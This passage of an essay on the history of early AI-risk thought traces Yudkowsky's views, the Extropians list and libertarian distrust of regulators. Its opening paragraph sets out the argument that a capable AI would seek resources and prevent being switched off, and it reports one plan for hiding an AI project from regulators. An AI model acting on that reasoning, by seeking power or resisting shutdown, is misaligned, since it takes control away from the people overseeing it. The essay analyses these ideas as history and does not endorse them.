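A simpler reason early AI risk writers said little about the owners of AI is that their main argument doesn't involve them. It starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal. Extra resources will usually help the AI achieve its goal, and being switched off will usually prevent it from doing so. A powerful enough AI will therefore try to gain resources and prevent interference unless its makers have given it goals that rule this out, which nobody knows how to do reliably. A government, a company and a charity would all face this problem, so a writer who accepts the argument doesn't need to ask which of them is the villain.

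Yudkowsky's history supports this explanation. During his first years on the Extropians list, he believed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what was right and do it, and that people should therefore build one as quickly as possible. Around 2000, he began to abandon the idea that intelligence leads to goodness. He was a libertarian both before and after, so his libertarianism cannot by itself explain the change.

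The argument explains why he ignored an owner's intentions while nobody knew how to control an AI, but it doesn't explain his reply to Hibbard. That reply rested on his faith that nobody able to build a Friendly AI would use it selfishly. His faith extended to government scientists as well as corporate ones, and it has no obvious source in free-market economics.

### No laboratories to examine

The AI industry barely existed in 2001, so it would have been odd to write at length about its political ambitions. No private laboratory looked capable of building an AI that could take over the world. Goertzel's company, Webmind, collapsed that year. DeepMind was not founded until 2010, and OpenAI not until 2015.

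But writers on AI risk were used to discussing technology that did not yet exist. Joy, Bostrom and Hibbard had all raised worries about private developers by 2003, and Yudkowsky had planned an entire AI industry. The absence of AI laboratories explains why the danger from private developers seemed less urgent to him, though he could have raised it at any time.

If this explanation is correct, interest in the power of private firms should have grown as the AI laboratories grew, and it broadly has. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google within a year or so of its purchase of DeepMind. A lasting prejudice in favour of private firms would not have faded so easily, particularly among people who owned them.

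### Distrust of regulators without the lists

Yudkowsky's low opinion of regulators is the part of his thinking closest to the views on the lists, and he has described where it came from. In a 2008 essay, *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. He also named Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* as an important influence when he was nine, about seven years before his first known post to the Extropians list. The book argued for technology and against people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence.

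Many people outside the mailing lists shared his view. Chiang says that for two decades technology workers had treated it as an axiom that governments had no authority over the internet. He dates this belief to a 1996 manifesto by John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Hughes described transhumanist politics as largely a product of American libertarianism, and found European transhumanists much less attached to it. Bostrom, a Swede, and Yudkowsky, an American, joined the same list at about the same time but came to opposite conclusions about regulation.

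Not everyone in American computing shared the habit. Joy, for example, called for inspections. The Extropians list probably reinforced what Yudkowsky already believed and gave him material to defend it with. He took his example of a futile ban from the Cypherpunks' fight, and their tools gave him a way to hide an illegal AI project. These borrowings are the strongest evidence of influence, and all concern how to resist a regulator.

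The lists may also have made it harder to act on suspicions about companies. Hughes noticed that libertarian Extropians sometimes worried about monopolists such as Microsoft, but found it difficult to ask the government to break them up, and put their hopes in free software instead. Other transhumanists were willing to call for government control. In 1996 David Berube argued in a series of essays called "Nanosocialism" that companies would never develop machines that freed households from buying their products, and that the state had to take charge of nanotechnology because of the danger of malicious use.

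Some people in effective altruism have suspected that libertarian instincts led AI risk writers to assume governments were too incompetent to react, and so to forecast that AI would transform the world without any political response. This may be true of some later forecasts, but it doesn't describe Yudkowsky in 2000 well, since he fully expected politicians to interfere.
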